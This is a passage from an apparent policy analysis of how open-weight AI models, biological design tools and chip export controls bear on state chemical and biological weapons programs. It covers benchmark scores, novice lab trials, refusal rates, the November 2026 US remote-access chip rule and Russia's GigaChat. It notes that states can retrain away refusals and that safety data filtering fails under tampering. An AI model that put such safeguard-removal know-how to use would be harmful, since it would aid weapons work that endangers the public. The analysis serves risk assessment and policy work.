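The evidence on chemistry is thinner. Reflection AI tested the 13 models on 408 multiple-choice questions from a public set on knowledge related to chemical weapons. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the company gives no human score. The questions have been public since 2024, so the models may have scored higher because they saw them in training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also notes this risk. None of these tests covers nuclear weapons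 work.

No measurement in biology or chemistry confirms the dates from the threshold argument. The results are what one would expect if open-weight models had passed the level of Opus 4, but nobody has published a test with a known score for that level.

Developers mostly use such tests to answer the narrower question of whether a new model adds risk beyond that of models already available. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk "Limited" partly because comparable models were already available. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a model from Meta, which performed at or below the level of similar open-weight models. This is reasonable for one release, since withholding Beam would deny a weapons program almost nothing. But if each new model scores two points above the previous best, the best downloadable model will be 20 points better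 after ten releases, even though each developer can truthfully claim to have added very little.

### Trials with novices

Question tests don't measure whether people can use the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

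The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. The estimated improvement across all the tasks was 1.4-fold, but the margin of error ran from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

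Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and about 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against AI having a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The trial bears directly on the May 2025 date. Its participants were similar to the people Anthropic's lower threshold describes, and the models they used, with safety filters off, included Claude Opus 4. Any significant help that model could give beginners did not show up in finished work within eight weeks. By the threshold argument, novices using the open-weight models of early 2026 should get roughly the same result.

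The effect of AI looks much larger in written tests. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, novices with AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. Much of that advantage apparently disappears in laboratory work.

In a smaller trial by Reflection AI, twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. A specialist marked the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial was too small to support that, and because nobody worked without a model, it could only compare the two models. When the concern is a rare catastrophe, the one person who scored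 56 may also matter more than the median of zero.

Neither trial resembles a state program, where nobody needs to learn how to use a pipette.

### Safeguards and private data

Reflection AI also measured how often the 13 models refuse dangerous biology questions, using 398 high-risk requests and 144 harmless ones. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. All 13 answered at least 97% of the harmless requests.

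High refusal rates help against curious or careless users, but they constrain a state much less, because its engineers can retrain a model whose weights it holds. The developer also cannot update that copy to fix a weakness found later. Refusals may be a poor guide to what a model can produce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which a model's readiness to refuse poorly predicted how risky its protein designs were.

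Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain biological data before training. This is more robust than training the model to refuse, because the model has less to reveal. The essay on open weights guesses that removing virology data might cut the risk from terrorists to a half or a third, since restoring the knowledge would take them some effort. It would take a state little effort, because a government with a biological weapons program has its own virologists and data.

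That data could also make a downloaded model more useful than the public version. A program that has run for decades has records of its experiments, including the failed ones, which scientific papers rarely report. Suppose it has 100,000 internal documents of 5,000 text fragments each. Fine-tuning the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model on all of them once would take:

- 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁸ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one chip for about three and a half days at its rated speed.

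Collecting and scanning a weapons program's documents, many of which may be on paper, incomplete or wrong, is far more work than the computing. Nobody outside such a program knows how much the documents would improve a model. A state can also test a model's suggestions in its own laboratories and keep the results, which an amateur mostly cannot do.

Safeguards on closed models also reduce the advantage of renting. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, and users get an answer from the older Claude Opus 5 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A program that cannot pass Anthropic's vetting for fuller access therefore mostly gets Opus 5's answers in biology, and a downloaded model lags Opus 5 by less than it lags the frontier.

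### Biological design tools

The threshold argument assumes that open models lag behind closed ones, which is often not true of biological design tools. Many are open from the start, so a state can have one of the best tools in a field on the day its developers release it. These tools are also usually smaller and cheaper to run than general models, although the largest take considerable computing power to train.

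Evo 2, a design tool, is an open model trained on genomes. It predicts and generates genetic sequences but, unlike a chatbot, does not explain its results to a beginner. The user has to know what to ask for, how to judge the output and how to test it, so design tools are far more useful to a state with trained biologists than to an amateur. General models may narrow that difference, since they can already run biological software on their own, according to Liu and colleagues.

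The Belfer Center considers AI-assisted pathogen design the most dangerous pathway in the long term. A state program can test such designs in secret, although each test takes time and money, and most designs probably fail.

Safeguards on these tools are rare. Evo 2's developers left some hazardous data out of its training, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as one of the few open-weight biological models whose developers explicitly filtered data for safety. The study found that this filtering does not reliably withstand tampering and may not stop a model from learning some of the abilities it was meant to lack. It tested only Evo 2 and a limited range of viruses, so filtering may work better or worse on other tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes hidden marks in the weights that help trace a copied model,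 but these can also be weakened or removed, and they would do little to stop a government that never publishes its copy.

### What would hold a state program back

Whether any of these models is good enough also depends on what the program lacks. One view is that states have always been held back mainly by a lack of materials, production capacity and the ability to test, rather than a lack of information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access, and stressed that no harm occurs until someone makes and releases a physical agent. The history of nuclear programs supports this view. Libya bought documents on weapon design from Khan's network, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in 2003.

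*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the chemistry questions that Reflection AI used, answers this objection for biology. It argues that automated laboratories and outside contractors may weaken the equipment bottleneck, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that knowing about more dangerous weapons raises the possible harm even if the physical obstacles remain. The last reason applies most strongly to states, because a government that already has laboratories and production plants can act on better information at once, though a model will change little for a state that has neither.

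A second dispute is about tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If weapons work depends heavily on this skill, a model's written guidance is not enough. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give it too much weight. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and argue that words can describe most of what such a project needs. They also questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. If they are right, downloadable models were good enough well before May 2025.

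Nobody followed that guidance in a laboratory, though, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly failed with newer models. The trial also partly supports Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although the task was thought to depend on tacit skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video may convey some of what text cannot. Tacit knowledge seems to be a real obstacle whose size varies a lot from task to task.

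The dispute matters more for a government starting from nothing or moving into an unfamiliar field than for an established program. A model could help such a government learn faster, but hiring one experienced scientist would probably help more.

The third view is that experts gain the most from AI, and that they gain the most from the best models. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice often cannot do either. This would weaken the threshold argument for states, because a program whose scientists benefit from every improvement loses something each month that its model is behind the frontier.

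The best public evidence on this question is an exercise in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, whose results the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams that included specialists had 16 hours to write proposals with the model on two stand-in problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the proposals without the model would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was 8.4 days. On each problem, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.

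If the graders are right, two days of work with Mythos 5.2 achieved what would otherwise have taken 15, and a program with a slightly older model would have saved much less time. But the figure is an estimate, not a comparison with teams who worked without AI. None of the proposals scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers of little relevance. An expert can catch such mistakes, but doing so uses up some of the time saved. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model is below CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what result would have put it above that threshold.

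No public trial has compared how experts like those in a state program perform over months of laboratory work with and without a model. Secrecy is part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and that testing is often illegal because these weapons are dangerous. Governments may therefore know more than the published studies show.

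A safer test would randomly assign a vaccine company's experienced researchers to a frontier model, a six-month-old open-weight model or no model, and compare how quickly they finish ordinary projects. The difference in speed between the first two groups would measure how much the lag slows experts, without anyone working on a weapon.

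## Whether chip export controls limit what a state can build

A government needs advanced chips to train its own frontier model or run someone else's. American companies design most of the best ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. How much this hinders a weapons program depends on whether it trains a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips, or runs a downloaded one for a small institute, which takes about 16.

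### Four jobs

Training a frontier model is the largest computing job. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Newer closed models have probably used more, but their developers don't publish figures. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training run by October 2026 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers can train a useful general model with far less computing power. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on. OpenAI reported 2.1 million for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that came close to o3 on biology questions. Both figures leave out experiments and failed runs, and OpenAI could also draw on what it had learned from much larger models.

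The largest biological design tools need about as much compute as those two models. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per letter:

- 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The American company EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of its protein model, ESM3. Most biological tools are much smaller.

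The amount of computing needed for fine-tuning varies widely. In 2023 a University of Washington team fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model in 24 hours on one chip. DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, including an experimental version. That is about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3, but it would take 16 chips more than a year.

Running a model for a small staff takes the least compute and is limited mainly by memory. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes, while DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 16 H200s. If 20 scientists together ask DeepSeek V4 Pro 250,000 questions a year, and it reads and writes a total of 10,000 text fragments for each, it uses 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year at about 10¹¹ operations per fragment. That is slightly less than it takes to fine-tune the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model once on 100,000 documents.

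Scientists increasingly give models long tasks instead of single questions. If each of the 250,000 requests became a task involving a million tokens, the total computation would rise a hundredfold to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The 16 chips, working at a tenth of their rated speed, could still keep up, finishing the work in about six months.

### The American chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China on October 7, 2022. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to the H800 a year later. In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and more chip-making equipment, according to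 Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

Since November 2023 the rules have also covered Chinese companies abroad. A firm in Singapore, for example, needs a licence for these chips if its ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Some exporters thought this requirement had lapsed when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed it. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied.

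In January 2026 the policy became looser for China itself. President Trump had announced in December that Nvidia could sell H200s to Chinese buyers if the US government received a 25% fee, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower power. Exporters have to meet several conditions:

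- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips.
- The buyer must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places, or whose parent companies are.

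The cap on shipments is generous. If Nvidia sold 200,000 H200s in the United States (an invented figure), the cap would let it send 100,000 to China. Running at 35% of their rated speed, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months.

The know-your-customer condition is more relevant to weapons programs because it concerns who uses a chip after the sale. But it requires a Chinese company to keep out its own country's military institutes, and American officials can inspect a Chinese data centre only if Beijing cooperates. The policy also treats Chinese companies better at home than abroad. BIS will review an Alibaba application for H200s in Shanghai case by case, but will presume denial if the chips are for Malaysia.

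These controls did not clearly cover renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could pay to use someone else's in a third country. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, but it changed its position in November.

### The November rule

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

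Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), and the rule also applies when the rented chips train models for such customers. A data centre operator that starts this kind of business after buying its chips must also get a licence. Operators already doing so have 90 days, or until February 17, 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping and social media sites, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

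Chip sellers have to ask what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers and who owns them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not answer, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. AI providers face no requirement this strong when they sell access to a model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. These country rules cover even a single server, so in theory they affect a small buyer more than the rental rule does.

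BIS may have trouble defending the rental rule in court. It earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. It now says the 2023 rule always covered chips bought to provide computing services to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban that will surprise many companies, and Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable.

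### Working out the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the unit in which US rules measure chip power. To get a chip's TPP, multiply its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit therefore works out as follows:

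- 12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.
- 758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second at the rated speed.
- At 35% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for training, 90 days give about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table compares the jobs above with what 758 H100s can do at that rate.

| Job | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 years |
| Largest Chinese training run by October 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 years |
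| Training DeepSeek V3 | 2.79 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| Training gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million chip-hours | 4 months |
| Training Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 weeks |
| Training the largest ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 weeks |
| Turning DeepSeek V3 into R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| A year of long tasks for 20 scientists | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP | About a day |
| Fine-tuning a 100-billion-weight model on 100,000 documents | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 20 minutes |

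The threshold puts frontier training out of reach, as BIS intended, but a customer who stays under it can take a few months to train a biological tool as large as any yet published. The executive order on AI that President Trump revoked had set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models. The 758 chips could do more computation than that in less than five days.

The 2 × 10²⁴ figure could also be too low. Chips do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but their TPP stays the same because each number is half as long. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers. The limit also restricts how much computing power a customer can use at one time, but not for how long, so a year of renting would give more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

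The limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's restricted customers combined, and it adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked to share work. This suits frontier training, where thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and a developer cannot easily split the job among unconnected sites. Smaller jobs do not need such links. An institute renting 16 H200s would use about 250,000 TPP, or 2% of the limit. It would come under the rule only if the data centre already rented out a lot of computing power to Chinese companies or others on the restricted list, and then only through the operator's customer checks.

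The rule also appears not to cover data centres in the United States, since it applies to chips exported or transferred abroad. The stalled 2024 proposal for identity checks at American cloud companies would have covered those data centres.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough because nobody counts smuggled goods directly. The Center for a New American Security put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

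The Department of Justice (2026) says prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the current administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, and two others of routing about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which calls itself a victim of the scheme.

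At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips. Together they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a little over two months. But smuggled chips probably go to many buyers, and perhaps none of them has enough for a run of that size.

Voice of America reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese documents, including purchase notices and building contracts, and found projects worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips. That sum includes construction and power supply, and some of the projects were only plans, so it is a poor measure of how many chips had arrived.

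Renting computing power abroad may now matter more to China than smuggling chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose rapidly up the list of importers of advanced AI chips as China lost access to them, and The National Law Review attributes much of that demand to data centres that sold computing power to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access may supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad.

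Most of this renting was legal, or at least most companies thought so. Legal rental is easier to stop than smuggling, because a large data centre is easy to see, needs a power connection and has a supplier that wants to stay in business. Malaysia's government said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. It reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years (Silberling, 2026, *The unfolding Jensen Huang scandal*). American investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China.

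The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the department's November 2026 statement does not announce charges against Megaspeed or identify the items involved.

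On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the first addition in 13 months. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that any diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba calls its listing a mistake and denies ever diverting restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

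Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026) reports that Singapore's police looked into possible false declarations about server purchases and did not find enough evidence of an offence, but warned Huang for knowingly understating her role at Megaspeed. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, and Malaysia is looking into whether Megaspeed's Malaysian unit sent chips on to China.

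Much of the press coverage was about Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and American officials' suspicion that she spied for China. Reuters could not verify the spying claims, China rejects them, and they are not evidence of where the chips went.

The Megaspeed case shows that the controls work slowly even against a very large and conspicuous buyer. BIS listed the company about two years after opening its investigation and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about the delay and asked whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A weapons institute's purchase would be thousands of times smaller and unlikely to attract the same attention.

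### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

If chip export controls affect weapons programs at all, they probably do so by slowing China's AI companies, which develop most of the best downloadable models. The chip shortage likely hurts these companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The largest Chinese training run used about 4% as much compute as Grok 4's.

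The lag between open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index has shown no clear trend since early 2025. Supporters of controls can argue that the lag would otherwise have shrunk, and that smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation have kept the controls from working properly. Critics can argue that Chinese engineers have learned to build capable models with less computing power, as DeepSeek did with V3. Both could be true, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

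The Institute for Progress estimate allows a rough calculation of what the November rule might achieve. If remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute and the rule ends it entirely, Chinese companies would have three-quarters of their compute left and would need to increase that by a third to recover the loss.

- If their remaining compute quadruples every year, this takes about two and a half months.
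- If it only doubles every year, it takes about five months.

The real delay could be longer, because companies may use rented chips for their most demanding training. It could also be shorter, because the rule is unlikely to end all renting and companies could buy H200s under the January policy or use chips made in China. A delay of a few months still seems a sensible guess.

Weapons programs that rely on downloaded models would then be delayed too. If a closed model crossed Anthropic's CB-2 threshold in March 2027, the first downloadable equivalent might arrive between mid-September 2027 and April 2028, instead of between July and November 2027. The extra months could help governments improve DNA screening or stockpile vaccines, though they matter less to a weapons program that has run for decades.

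The controls could also change how many open-weight models Chinese companies publish. A chip shortage can delay releases, as it reportedly did at Z.ai. But a company without enough chips to serve foreign customers also has a reason to publish its weights, so that customers can run the model on their own hardware. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger. American companies publish open-weight models too, and controls on China do not slow those.

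### The small jobs

The controls do much less to stop a state from fine-tuning or running a downloaded model. The institute's sixteen chips are equal to about one in 9,000 of the chips smuggled into China in 2024, by the Center for a New American Security's central estimate. If smugglers charged double the normal price, the sixteen would cost about $1 million instead of half a million, which would not stop a government.

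The weakness of US chip export controls is more in detecting weapons use than in the law itself. US export rules require a licence for any item, however small, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The November rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) does not change that. But a front company will not tell the seller what a server is for, and a weapons institute can run a language model on the same kind of server as a hospital.

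Training a large biological design tool takes hundreds of chips for months, which is a noticeable purchase for a secret program in a small country but a modest one for a large state. Many of the best tools are already open, though, so a program would rarely have to train one from scratch.

The strongest case for the controls in weapons work rests on scale. The long tasks of 20 scientists would use about half the capacity of 16 chips, so 20,000 scientists would need about 8,000 chips, more than ten times the November limit. If AI models eventually do much of the research, a country's chip count could determine how much research it does, including on weapons. By that reasoning, limiting China's total is worthwhile even if no control ever stops a single server.

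The main weakness of the argument that chip export controls limit a state's weapons work is that governments prioritize. When chips are scarce, a state will supply its secret weapons institute first, so the shortage mostly affects commercial users. The argument is stronger for a country with very few chips and for a program that wants to run thousands of models at once.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, defends the November rule as keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protecting America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Protecting that lead is a much more realistic aim than keeping chips from ill-intentioned users, at least when the user is a small institute. But it fits badly with the January policy, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent H200s in Malaysia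 can apply to buy them for use at home.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, where he says its market share fell from 95% to zero that year. But he has a point about the long run. If Chinese chips become good enough for most work, the United States will have less power over every job on the list, starting with the small ones.

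The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would reach the small jobs more directly by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. If a server sold to a trading company in Malaysia turned up in another country, the seller could find out without waiting for an inspection. A program could stop the server from reporting by keeping it on a closed network. The missing reports would be only a weak warning, since servers also stop reporting when they break or lose their connection, but at present a seller usually gets no warning.

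## Domestic AI in Russia, Iran and North Korea under sanctions

American chip controls also cover Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the main American AI companies refuse customers in all three, but the three governments promote their own AI models. A weapons institute in one of these countries could use the domestic model or download a stronger one from China. The domestic model is worth having only if it handles the national language better, if officials trust it more, or if foreign developers stop publishing model weights.

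### Russia's models

Sber, Russia's largest bank, makes GigaChat, the best-known family of Russian general models. The state owns a majority of the bank. Sber has published the weights of four large GigaChat versions in about a year.

| Release | Model | What Sber claimed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | Beats DeepSeek on Russian-language tasks |
| March 2026 | GigaChat Ultra | Developed and trained entirely in Russia |
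| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Close to DeepSeek V3.2 on some measures, at almost half the size |
| Late 2026 | GigaChat 4 | In the leading group of six open-weight models |

Sber says it trained GigaChat from random weights instead of starting with someone else's finished model. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on an earlier version, supports this by listing a team for the first and most expensive stage of training, with five people who prepared the data and three who ran the training. Anyone can also compare the published weights with those of other models, although the results can be inconclusive. In July 2025, for example, an anonymous group argued from patterns in the weights that one of Huawei's models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei denied it.

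GigaChat 3 used design features that DeepSeek had published, which does not mean that it used DeepSeek's weights. For GigaChat 3.5, Sber's engineers adopted their own version of linear attention. A standard model checks each new word against all the text before it, which slows it down on long documents, while a model with linear attention updates a running summary. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026) reports that the new version handles long texts up to four times faster and that Sber trained it mainly on text written by people. If so, distillation probably contributed little to it.

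All of these performance claims come from Sber. By Sber's July account (Sber 2026), GigaChat 3.5 was about seven months behind DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2025. Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months, which puts GigaChat 3.5 roughly a year behind the frontier.

GigaChat 4 seems to have closed some of the gap. According to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives*, it scored 86 points in Russian conversation, compared with 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and tied for first on general tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Sber chose the competitors, leaving out every closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in November. Alibaba had also already released newer models than Qwen 3.5. An outside laboratory could settle whether the gap has narrowed by downloading GigaChat 4 and running its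 own tests, as CAISI did with the Chinese models.

A model's size may matter more than its rank to an institute with few chips. GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview has 702 billion weights, and Sber says version 3.5 is about half as large, so version 3.5 probably has around 350 billion. At one byte per weight, it could fit on three H200 chips, compared with 12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Yandex, the Russian search company, has both trained models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. It trained YandexGPT 5 Lite, an 8-billion-parameter model from early 2025, on about 15 trillion tokens. It built the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro by further training the published weights of Qwen 2.5. T-Bank, a Russian online bank, also built its models on Qwen. Yandex launched a newer family, Alice AI, in October 2025.

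Sber wants to control the first stage of training. According to the Russian marketing news site Sostav (2026), Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI work, told the news outlet RBC that a company adapting an open model risks losing some of the model's basic knowledge and cannot rely on getting updates. The same month, Russia's digital ministry published a draft law that would define "sovereign", "national" and "trusted" models and require developers to build and train them in Russia. A model built on Qwen would have trouble meeting those requirements.

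### Russian chips, staff and users

Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used for AI, were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. Russia had bought some before the full invasion of Ukraine. In November 2021 Yandex entered three supercomputers in the Top500 ranking, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. At 35% of their rated speed, those chips would need:

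- For YandexGPT 5 Lite, 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about three weeks.
- For GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, with 36 billion active weights and assuming the same amount of text, about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three months.
- For a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 38 years.

Russia could therefore train its present models on chips it owned before the war. More have arrived since through other countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 Dell servers built for AI to Russia within five months. If each held eight H100s, that would be almost 8,900 chips, which would take five years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. One trading route can apparently supply enough chips to train a respectable national model, but not a frontier one.

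Russia has also lost engineers. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year, but that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. When Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024, it kept about 1,300 staff abroad, and they became the AI computing company Nebius. These losses probably hurt, but the small teams named in the GigaChat paper suggest that a country doesn't need thousands of specialists to train a decent model.

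At the start of 2025, President Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to develop AI cooperation with China, and Sberbank then announced plans for joint research with Chinese scientists. Most of the visible help Russian developers get from China requires no agreement, because Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their model weights and methods publicly.

There is little public information about military users. Russia's defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U drone, which can find targets by itself, and found an Nvidia module inside a small Chinese computer. Such a drone needs image recognition, which takes much less computing power than running a chatbot. Some Russian engineers working on drones have preferred Claude, including the freelance team in Anthropic's report.

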